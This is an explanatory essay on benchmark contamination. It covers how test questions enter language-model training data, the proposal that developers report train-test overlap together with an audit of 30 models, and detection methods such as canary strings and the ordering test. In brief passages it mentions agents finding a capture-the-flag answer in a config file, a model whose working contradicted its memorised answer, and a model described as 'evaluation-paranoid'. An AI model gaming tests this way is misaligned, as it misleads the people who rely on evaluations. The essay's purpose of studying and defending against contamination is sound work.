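# Publishing Training Data or Train-Test Overlap Reports, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

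## Why a benchmark score depends on what the model was trained on

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the heads of technology companies now also quote their results to investors on benchmarks such as MMLU, which has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

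A benchmark score depends partly on how capable the model is and partly on how much of the test was in its training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had the answer key beforehand, and nobody can tell from the marks which is which. With AI models, outsiders also usually cannot inspect the training data.

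### Training sets and test sets

Machine learning researchers have long guarded against this by splitting their data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they score it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form of this practice to DARPA, the US defense research agency that funded much early AI work. After years of grand promises and few results, DARPA needed a way to judge whether projects were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, under which it set concrete problems, made the data for building models public, and scored the models on data held back from training.

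Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark as having a problem to solve, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. In their example, MNIST, a model must name the handwritten digit in a small grayscale image. Its score is the share of test images it gets right, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

A benchmark score is the fraction of test items a model answers correctly, and people use it to estimate how the model would do on new items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this estimate. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Training on the test items breaks the first condition. A longer test reduces the error due to chance, but if a fifth of the items were in the training data, the advantage they give stays the same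 size however long the test is.

In the older practice, a benchmark's designer generally divided the data into a training set and a test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this split persists over time. Statistical theory called for keeping the test set secret, but practitioners usually put it on the internet for anyone to use. The split worked, to the extent it did, because people trained only on the training set. It worked rather well for ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark at the center of AI progress in the 2010s. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet largely carried over to other datasets, though their scores did not.

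That arrangement ended with language models. As Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, developers now choose their own training data, much of it scraped from the web, and often keep it private, while other people write the tests and often publish them. A developer can therefore download a public test and search its own training data for the questions, but hardly anyone else can search that data.

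Zhang and colleagues define *train-test overlap* as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. Training data here means everything a model learns from. It includes the very large body of text used first, in pretraining, and the worked examples and practice tasks that developers use to refine the model later, in post-training. A developer that searched only its pretraining text could miss test questions in its post-training data.

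### How overlap can reverse a ranking

Two models take a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions. Model A's training data contains 200 of the questions, and Model B's contains none. Model A answers 95% of those 200 correctly and 70% of the other 800. Model B answers 72% of each group correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 questions in A's training data | 190 right (95%) | 144 right (72%) |
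| The other 800 questions | 560 right (70%) | 576 right (72%) |
| All 1,000 questions | 750 right (75%) | 720 right (72%) |

Model A leads by three points on a published leaderboard, but model B leads by two on the clean subset, the 800 questions for which nobody found any overlap. Unless the other 200 questions are simply easier, the clean subset is the better guide to how the models would do on new questions.

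Suppose now that A's developer published only the overlap figure, 20%. A reader could work out that A got between 550 and 750 of the other 800 questions right, since anywhere from none to 200 of its 750 correct answers could have come from the overlapping ones. Its clean score is therefore between 68.75% and 93.75%. That range gives the reader reason to doubt the ranking, but it is far too wide to settle it. For that, the reader needs the clean-subset scores of both models.

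The ranking in the example is wrong because the two models had unequal exposure to the test questions. Had B trained on the same 200 questions and gained as much from them as A did (25 percentage points, or 50 more right answers), it would have scored 77% to A's 75%. Both scores would have been too high, but the order would have been right. The Max Planck Institute essay compares models to students and notes that a worse model may simply have crammed better for the test. Companies each assemble their own training data in private, so there is little reason to expect their models to have had equal exposure.

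### How test questions get into training data

Zhang and colleagues name three ways that train-test overlap arises. The simplest is that benchmark designers post their test sets on public sites for sharing code and datasets, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and developers who scrape the web for training text collect those test sets too. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for 24 benchmarks. They counted an item as present when at least 80% of its 50-character snippets appeared exactly. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web text up to 2022, they found 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the items they found in that collection included both the question and the correct answer, in the benchmark's own format.

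Newer tests also appear in web text after a delay. AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, was absent from the two older collections that Xu and colleagues searched, but three of the problems were in a web crawl from early 2025. Some copies get online indirectly, when quizzes reuse test items or when blog posts and papers quote one as an example. These figures describe publicly downloadable text, which developers select and filter before training. The MMLU figure is therefore a reason to ask about a given model's training data, but it doesn't show what that data contains.

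Even careful developers can train on benchmark questions without noticing. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the training data for the language model Soofi S included paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level question-and-answer benchmark. The team tracked benchmark scores throughout the last phase of training and would have investigated a sudden jump on one test. But the paraphrases were so diluted among other material that the score rose slowly, and the team could not distinguish the rise from real improvement. The team now checks each part of its training data against a list drawn from the dataset's original publication, and searches the final mixture for the tests it reports.

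The second route doesn't require a copy of the test, because many designers build their tests from public text. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. Xu and colleagues found 40.1% of the SQuAD items they sampled in DCLM-baseline, their highest figure for that collection. For tests of this kind, they matched the passages and not the questions, so the figure may reflect ordinary copies of Wikipedia as much as leaked copies of SQuAD.

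Programming tests have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. In each, the model must write a fix for an issue that human programmers have already resolved in public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had used its model GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the problem's identifier.

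OpenAI also describes a subtler case, in which the tests for one problem required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and the software version that had introduced it. That information is in the project's release notes, which are ordinary documentation and not part of the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping a test secret does not keep related material out of training data. They give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark whose designer wrote the questions from published case reports. Those reports are in standard web crawls, even though the questions never leak.

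Testing itself is the third way benchmark questions can enter training data. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, a researcher has to send the developer the questions, and the developer may store them and train on them later. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research papers that had evaluated ChatGPT's models in roughly the first year after its release. In 90 of them, researchers had used the public web interface, submitting a total of about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. In several cases, they had also supplied the correct answers. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the web interface, but not on material sent through its API, the paid channel for software developers. OpenAI therefore had the questions and had reserved the right to train on them, but nobody outside the company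 could tell whether it did.

Test designers now plan for the risk that their tasks will end up in training data. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, requires companies to agree not to retain its data when it tests their models. It still calls the tasks it sends them "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the test about once a year. In June 2026 it declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping the data for a period, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. One product summary, *Anthropic Mythos*, gives that period as 30 days for Anthropic's Mythos-class models and adds that the company promised not to train new Claude models on the data. ARC Prize objected to storage because it could not observe whether the stored data was used for training.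 It has since given scores of around 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models on its newest test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

A model with access to the web or to stray files can also find answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues count this as contamination, but it doesn't involve training data, so a developer could publish all of its training data without revealing whether this had happened.

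### Overlap, contamination and openness

Much of the literature calls all of this contamination. Zhang and colleagues prefer "overlap" because the presence of test text in the training data is not necessarily a fault. Some of the matches they found between tests and a public training collection were stock phrases from law-school admission questions, or lines from news articles that a test happened to quote. For Angulo and colleagues, whether prior access counts as contamination depends on what the score is claimed to show. It is contamination when it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Training on histories of Rome is therefore no problem for a test of knowledge of Roman history, but if a model has memorized the answers to a reasoning test, its score is not good evidence that it can reason.

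The word "open" also causes confusion. Many developers release a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it, but the weights don't let anyone search the training text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 model releases, classing 27 as open-weight and 14 as open-source or reproducible. All 14 gave enough information for outsiders to replicate the training data, but none of the 27 did. Some gap was to be expected because access to data was part of how the paper classified the models, though perhaps not such a complete one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Some developers do release more, including a Swiss public consortium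 that released its model's weights, data and training code together. Anyone can measure the overlap between such a model's training data and any test, including tests written after the model's release.

For most models, the public depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. Since 2023, a team led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures, most recently in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 13 companies in that edition averaged 41 points. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that companies are most opaque about their training data and the computing power they use.

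Zhang and colleagues want any developer that reports a score on a public test to publish its training data, statistics on how much that data overlaps with the test, or both. Whether this is a good idea depends partly on whether keeping tests secret or inferring overlap from a model's answers would work better, and on what developers would lose by publishing their data. The proposal also depends on two assumptions, that developers can measure overlap well enough for the figures to be useful and that overlap changes scores enough to matter. If both are true, the remaining questions are whether publicly scoring companies on transparency has led them to disclose more, what they report when nothing compels them, and whether disclosure laws would make them disclose the rest.

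## The case for publishing training data or overlap statistics

Zhang and colleagues argued for disclosure in a paper first released in 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They point out that outsiders cannot measure overlap. They also say that public tests are the industry standard and predict that these tests will stay in use whatever else researchers invent.

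Zhang and colleagues see uses for secret tests, newly written tests and black-box detection, which estimates overlap from a model's answers. But people will keep quoting scores on public tests, and someone will have to judge how far those scores can be trusted. The paper therefore presents disclosure as a complement to these methods. For example, an outside researcher could use black-box detection to check a figure that a developer had published.

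### What the proposal asks of developers

The duty covers only the public tests on which a developer chose to report scores, and no outside body draws up a list of tests. A company that reports only an MMLU score would have to publish an overlap figure only for MMLU, and a company that reports no scores on public tests would not have to publish any overlap figures.

A developer that keeps its training data private can meet the duty with overlap statistics, by giving a figure for each test it reported and explaining how it got that figure. It may use any method and publish the results in a model card (a short document describing a model) or a similar report.

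Letting companies publish overlap statistics instead of their training data makes the proposal much easier for them to accept. A rival that reads "4% of the questions appeared in our training data" learns very little about where the data came from. A company that dislikes the requirement can also easily avoid it by no longer quoting its test score.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how that might work in practice. While checking for overlap, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data. It disclosed this in a footnote and left BIG-bench out of its results. The proposal therefore would not have required an overlap figure for BIG-bench, which seems right for OpenAI's own claims. But other people can still run GPT-4 on BIG-bench and publish the scores, and the proposal would not require OpenAI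 to help anyone interpret them.

### How far the comparison with confidence intervals holds

Zhang and colleagues compare the duty to the norm in statistics that anyone who publishes an estimate should also give a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that allows for chance. Statisticians construct 95% intervals so that, over many studies, about 95% of them contain the true value.

Model A in the earlier example answered 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 75% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or roughly 72.3% to 77.7%. But A's accuracy on the 800 questions it had not trained on was only 70%, which is below that range. The interval reflects chance variation in which questions were on the test, but not the effect of having trained on some of them. Readers who want the interval therefore have at least as much reason to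 want the overlap statistics.

The comparison also fits the limited scope of the duty, because statisticians need to report intervals only for the results they publish.

Overlap is harder to calculate consistently than a confidence interval. Statisticians have several formulas for the interval around a percentage, but on a test of 1,000 questions they all give nearly the same answer. Developers have no agreed method for measuring overlap, and they disagree about how long a matching passage must be and how much of a question must match. Zhang and colleagues take no position on which method is best, and they acknowledge that these differences make companies' figures hard to compare. If one company reports 2% overlap and another reports 10%, the second may just have searched more thoroughly.

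This gives companies a reason to search badly for overlap. Not all of them have done so. For Llama 3.1, Meta chose the matching threshold for each test that made the estimated effect on scores largest. But readers have to take such choices on trust. Although they can recompute a simple confidence interval from the score and the number of questions, they would need the training data to recompute an overlap figure.

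Unlike a confidence interval, an overlap figure also isn't in the same units as the score. OpenAI found matches in GPT-4's training data for 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. GPT-4 answered 25 of those 39 correctly (64%) and 51 of the other 61 (84%), so its score rose when OpenAI removed the matching questions. On a set of 55 multiple-choice questions from a high-school English literature exam, 45 had matches, and GPT-4 did better on those (76%) than on the rest (60%, though that is only six out of ten). A reader who knew only that the overlap was 39% on one test and 82% on the other could not have guessed that removing the matching questions would raise the first score and lower the second.

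Clean-subset scores would show the direction, but Zhang and colleagues do not include them in their proposed minimum. OpenAI and Alibaba have published these scores for some of their tests, and the proposal would be stronger if it required them.

### An audit of 30 models

To find out how many developers already met their standard, Zhang and colleagues audited 30 models, each from a different developer. They started with the models on a Stanford MMLU leaderboard and added others they considered important. They chose each developer's latest flagship model with published benchmark results, counting only results released before September 1, 2024. They left out developers such as China's Baidu that had published no results on public language benchmarks.

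For each model, they gathered the papers, technical reports and web pages that might discuss overlap, and listed every public benchmark the developer had reported a score on. They then read the documents and searched them for "contamination", "overlap" and "gram". The last term catches "n-gram", a run of n consecutive words or word fragments, the usual unit for matching test text against training text.

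A model earned one point if its training data was public or if its developer had reported overlap on the tests it chose, with enough detail to be meaningful and a clear account of the method. Removing test material before training also counted, as an implicit report of zero overlap. All other models scored zero. The authors then contacted every developer whose model scored zero, and those developers could point out anything the authors had missed or supply new information for publication.

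Six models passed before the authors contacted any developers. Four passed because their training data was public, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 passed because the companies had published overlap statistics. Of the 24 developers the authors contacted, three supplied enough information to pass. The enterprise AI company Writer ran a script the authors provided, Alibaba added an overlap analysis to its technical report, and Apple, which had already filtered its training data, specified which benchmarks it had filtered for.

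| Model | Developer | How it earned the point | Tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Open training data | Any |
| OLMo | AI2 | Open training data | Any |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | Together AI | Open training data | Any |
| StarCoder 2 | BigCode | Open training data | Any |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Published statistics | 6 of the 8 it reported |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | Published statistics | 15 |
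| Palmyra X V3 | Writer | Statistics, on request | All 9 it reported, and others |
| Qwen2 | Alibaba | Statistics, on request | 8 of the 14 it reported |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple | Filtering, with details on request | 12 of the 24 it reported |

That left 21 models with a score of zero. (The paper's text gives 23 at one point, but its table lists 21.) One was Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Google had mentioned overlap but given too little detail about its method. The paper reports finding no overlap analysis for the other 20, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-2.

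A request from university researchers raised the number of developers that passed without opening their data from two to five. For those three additional companies, neither the cost of the search nor the need for secrecy can have been a serious obstacle. Writer published its results even though it found some overlap on 13 of the 27 test sets it searched for, including the programming test HumanEval and the mathematics test MATH. However, 21 of the 24 developers did not provide what the researchers asked for, even though the alternative was a zero in a published table.

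The audit covers well-known developers rather than a random sample, so its result of 9 out of 30 can't be generalized to the whole industry. It was also somewhat generous to OpenAI. By the deadline, OpenAI had released a newer flagship, GPT-4o, with a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. The audit scored GPT-4 instead because GPT-4o did not yet have a full paper. OpenAI therefore earned its point from a report that was about eighteen months old.

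### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

One objection to the audit is that it can award the same point for very different amounts of information. EleutherAI earned its point with data that anyone can search for any test. OpenAI earned the same point by checking three short snippets of each question against GPT-4's pretraining text. It ignored the answers and did not search the post-training data, which it said was far smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question.

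Zhang and colleagues reply that they had no fair way to grade the methods, which they call "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive", so they set a minimum threshold instead. They hope the methods will improve and become more uniform as more developers report overlap.

This is a good answer on the quality of the methods, since nobody can mark a company down for its choice of method until there is some agreement about which is right. But it doesn't explain why the audit ignored coverage. Counting how many of a developer's reported tests have an overlap figure doesn't depend on agreement about methods, and the paper's own criterion requires a number "for each test set". On a strict reading, GPT-4, Qwen2 and Apple Intelligence all fail it, and only Writer, and perhaps Meta, would have passed without releasing their data.

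Partial coverage matters because the company decides which tests to leave out. A score such as "8 of 14" would have been as easy to publish as a score of 1, and it would have given Alibaba a reason to cover the other six tests.

### GPT-4 on programming contests

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for disclosure with two disputed claims about what a model could do. In the first, they say, OpenAI reported state-of-the-art performance for GPT-4 on a set of problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions, and claimed that there was no contamination. According to them, later tests showed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

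The later tests did take place, but OpenAI had not claimed strong contest results for GPT-4. It tested the model on ten recent contests of about six problems each, allowing ten attempts per problem, and reported a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of human competitors. OpenAI also reported 0% overlap for those contests, and the later tests do not contradict that figure.

Horace He, a machine learning engineer, ran the tests on older problems. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports that He gave GPT-4 ten old and ten recent problems from the site's easy category, and that the model solved all of the old ones and none of the recent ones. If the two groups had been equally hard for the model, the chance that all ten of its successes would fall in the older group would be 1 in 184,756.

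The newer problems may have been harder, so the newsletter also tested GPT-4 on easy problems that were closer together in time, all from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12, and its training data ended that September. Contest problems are unlikely to have become that much harder in a week. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, without internet access.

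Larger studies have found similar results. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 performed much worse on Codeforces problems published after September 2021, across difficulty levels and problem types. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) also tested problems from Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming puzzles, and found that the models' success rates depended on a problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, where programmers post their solutions.

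GPT-4 had almost certainly memorized old Codeforces problems, but AI Snake Oil noted in its original post that this did not affect the score OpenAI published, because OpenAI had used recent problems. OpenAI also published an overlap statistic for that score, so no one was misled for lack of one. The proposal would not have required a statistic for the older problems, since OpenAI reported no score on them. If OpenAI had reported one, an overlap statistic would have been a useful warning, provided that the search for overlap was good enough. AI Snake Oil doubted that it was, because OpenAI's method would miss a problem if someone had changed its names and numbers.

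The Codeforces case is good evidence that memorization can make a model look far more capable than it is. But researchers discovered this by comparing the model's results on old and new problems, which they could do without OpenAI's help.

### Claude on capture-the-flag tasks

The second case is *Cybench* (2024), a public benchmark that tests AI agents on 40 hacking tasks from capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In these competitions, organizers hide a string of text, the flag, in something like a vulnerable website or an encrypted file, and competitors score by finding it. The benchmark's software compares an agent's answer with an answer key, so an agent that remembers the flag can pass without doing any hacking.

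Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* called 2024 a "zero to one" moment in cybersecurity, citing Claude's improvement on capture-the-flag exercises. Zhang and colleagues contrast this claim with a finding by the research lab Transluce that Claude had memorized answers to tasks of this kind.

Overlap statistics would have been more useful here than in the Codeforces case. For public tasks, Anthropic could have searched its training data for the flags and published solutions, then reported Claude's score on the tasks where it found neither. Since the claim was about improvement over a year, readers would have needed these figures for both the older and newer models. A model trained later has had more opportunity to train on solutions to the same tasks, so some of its improvement could come from overlap.

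Even so, the statistics would not have settled the matter. A search like OpenAI's, which ignored answers, would have missed the flags, and a search for copies of the task descriptions could miss a walkthrough in someone else's words. Models can also find answers during a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) learned this when agents discovered a Cybench flag that had accidentally ended up in a configuration file. If some of Anthropic's evidence came from unpublished tasks it had written itself, statistics on public tests would not have applied to that evidence.

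Competitions with new challenges give more direct evidence of whether Claude could hack, because it is less likely to have memorized the flags. During 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in such competitions, which were designed mainly for humans. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that it often placed in the top 25% of competitors but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

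Evaluators can also read the record of what an agent did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes this kind of check on 6,390 attempts, ten by each of nine models at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. An agent that submits the right flag before doing anything to find it has probably memorised it.

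## The case for protecting the tests or detecting overlap from outside

There are good reasons not to rely on developers. They have an incentive to report low overlap, and even honest ones make mistakes. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that bugs can cause filters to leave test questions in the training data, and that developers check only the tests they select. Most of the developers that Zhang and colleagues contacted did not supply what the researchers asked for.

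If test questions are secret or new, scores can be taken roughly at face value without searching the training data. For old public tests, researchers can look for signs of overlap in the model itself, even without the developer's cooperation.

### Private tests

The owner of a private test keeps some or all of the questions off the internet and scores the models itself. Zhang and colleagues give SQuAD and SEAL, a set of tests from the data company Scale AI, as examples.

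Even a private test is exposed when it is run through an API, because the model's owner can see every question in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes. The usual remedy is an agreement with whoever runs the model. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer screen, requires the operator to agree not to train on the private questions, let staff inspect them, or keep them beyond short-lived operating logs. If the operator can't promise this, the private test shouldn't go ahead. But the benchmark's owner can't check whether the operator keeps the promise, which was also ARC Prize's objection to letting Anthropic store its tasks.

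A pilot in August 2026 replaced part of that promise with a technical barrier. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. The environment hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators, and both sides could verify this cryptographically. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from unpublished sets belonging to Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. The environment was a Google Cloud product, so the evaluators still relied on Google's engineering, but no longer on its promise not to look at the questions.

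Even a test that never leaks takes a lot of work. Its questions have to be written from scratch, because questions adapted from public documents may overlap with the model's training data. OpenAI has domain experts write the tasks for its GDPval benchmark in private and trained reviewers grade the results, an approach it calls resource-intensive.

Keeping a test secret also hides its faults. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as checks that rejected correct solutions. Anyone could have done that review, because the benchmark is public. Zhang and colleagues warn that with a private test, everyone depends on one organization's judgment that the questions are sound, unless it shares them with a trusted third party.

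### Tests newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended. The benchmark's designer doesn't need to keep the question secret or trust anyone to filter it out of the training data. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, therefore add new questions at regular intervals.

Zhang and colleagues list several drawbacks of replacing tests with new ones. New questions cost money, and some fields may not have a steady supply of them. A new test built from old Wikipedia articles may still contain text that models have trained on. Progress is also harder to track, because last year's model and this year's answered different questions.

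The protection also ends when developers train their next models. The AIME mathematics competition has new questions every year, but when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, it found that some had entered the model's training data. On a question about the divisors of 2025, the model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic searched the training data and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models, all of which its filters had missed.

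A replacement test may not stay useful for long either. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found rarer and milder signs of memorization. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. Real skill may explain much of that rise, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

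This approach also requires knowing when the developer stopped training the model. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) used texts from 2026 as examples of material that recent models should not have seen. The developers of two of the models, Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had not published cutoff dates, so Lau and colleagues could not rule out that those models had seen some of the texts.

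### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique run of characters that a benchmark's designer puts in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, at least one document containing it remained in the training data.

BIG-bench introduced canary strings in 2022, and many later benchmarks included its string in their own. The blog post *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4 and two older Claude models had learned the BIG-bench string, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can still reproduce it.

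Gemini's recital of a canary string shows that Google didn't filter on that string, but not that Gemini trained on test questions. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* took the recital as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Google's Dave Orr then confirmed that the company doesn't filter on canary strings and uses other methods. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini explained that Google removes text containing the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without a string. Blog posts about AI testing sometimes quote the string without any questions, so a model can learn it without seeing the test.

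Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic does filter on canary strings. It also removes documents with five or more exact question-and-answer matches, and those that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. Either the string itself or some version of it got past the filter.

Canary strings take little effort to add, and using both kinds of filter would be better than using one. But both still depend on developers to do the filtering. The string is also lost when somebody copies a question without it or rewrites the question, as happened with the AIME. Anthropic suggests that people who use public tests also attach canary strings to their models' answers.

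### The ordering test

When a model already exists and a test is already public, the remaining option is to look for traces of the test in the model. Oren and colleagues devised the method for this with the firmest statistical basis.

Everyone who downloads a benchmark file gets its questions in the same order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, but one that was may have learned which question follows which. To check, researchers join the questions into one long text and measure the probability the model assigns to it, then shuffle the questions and repeat.

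A file of four questions has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. A tester can rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 24 ranks, so it has a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of coming first.

A real test has far too many orders to try, so researchers take a random sample. If they make *m* shuffles, and the model finds *k* of them more probable than the published order, the p-value is

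p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a researcher makes 99 shuffles, and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published order. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03, which means a model that wasn't trained on the file would give a result at least this strong 3% of the time. The probability that this model wasn't trained on the file is a different number, because it also depends on how common such training is. A researcher who flags a model only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of the models that weren't trained on the file.

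With 99 shuffles, p can never be lower than 0.01, which is weak evidence for anyone testing many models. In their main version, Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into blocks of neighboring questions, usually 50, and shuffle within each block. For each block they record

s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

If the model never saw the file, these differences should average about zero. A t-test then checks whether their average is further from zero than chance would explain, and gives the p-value.

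To see how much exposure the method needs, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. They first shuffled each set to make its order arbitrary, then included between one and 100 copies of it in the training data.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
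| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 3 × 10⁻¹³, effectively zero |
| 50 or 100 | PIQA and three MMLU subjects | Effectively zero |

The test detected none of the sets that appeared once and all of those that appeared ten times or more. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, it detected some sets at two copies, and the threshold was around four.

These results depend on three conditions. First, the published order must be arbitrary, which it is not if the designer numbered the questions or grouped them by topic. Second, the model must have trained on the file nearly word for word and in its published order, so the test cannot detect training on paraphrases or source documents. Third, the researcher needs the model's probabilities, and Lau and colleagues report that major providers increasingly restrict or withhold them.

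Oren and colleagues' test falsely flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for models that could not have trained on MMLU, so they set those files aside. Across four public models and eight benchmarks, they found little sign of widespread verbatim copying. The strongest evidence was for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with p = 0.001, but they caution that this is borderline given the number of tests they ran. Because the method misses files that appear only once in the training data, the other results suggest only that the models had not seen most of these files many times.

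The ordering test can easily give a false alarm when a benchmark groups similar questions together. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) ran the test on four models that answer questions about medical images, using three benchmarks. Two of the twelve combinations gave p-values below 0.01. One was LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. But BLIP-2, a general-purpose model with no known training on medical questions, gave almost the same result. This is probably because PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, so neighboring questions resemble each other and any model may assign the published order a higher probability.

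The other hit, Qwen2.5-VL on the benchmark SLAKE-En, held up because BLIP-2 and a second comparison model showed no preference for the published order. The clearest result came from a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, where all five medical and general models in that part of the audit preferred the published order and BLIP-2 did not. The ordering test can therefore work outside the laboratory, but only when compared against a model that is very unlikely to have seen the benchmark.

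### Word probabilities and prompted completions

Other methods test individual passages, and some of these use the probabilities a model assigns to single words. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model gives very low probability, and text it trained on contains fewer. Min-K% Prob scores a passage by its least probable words and treats an unusually high score as a sign that the model trained on it. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this method and its successor, Min-K%++, detect exact copies well but are weaker on paraphrases.

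Xu, Wu and Ryu also tried the newer version, which compares each model's score on a question with the median score of the other models. On SLAKE-En, about 24% of the questions were suspiciously easy for two models, well above the 5% that would trigger a flag. The two models also had the same 25 easiest questions. In an earlier draft, Xu, Wu and Ryu took such agreement as evidence of shared training data. They withdrew that interpretation after adding BLIP-2, for which 20% of the questions were suspiciously easy, largely the same ones. They advise against using either signal without an outside comparison model.

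Another approach is to give the model the name of a dataset and the beginning of an item, and check whether it can recite the rest. OpenAI used a more elaborate version to test other models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned the models, with up to 15 attempts per problem, and a separate model checked that its questions had not given the answer away. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

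A model's long, exact quotation from a test is hard to explain unless the model was exposed to that text, and anyone can check the quotation against the original. But a model may fail to recite an item it trained on, so prompting for quotations can't measure how much of a test was in the training data.

### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers can count a detector's errors only on models whose training data they know. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used such models, including Pythia and OLMo 2, to test three leading methods that rely on word probabilities. The methods gave 335 verdicts, of which 201 (60%) were correct.

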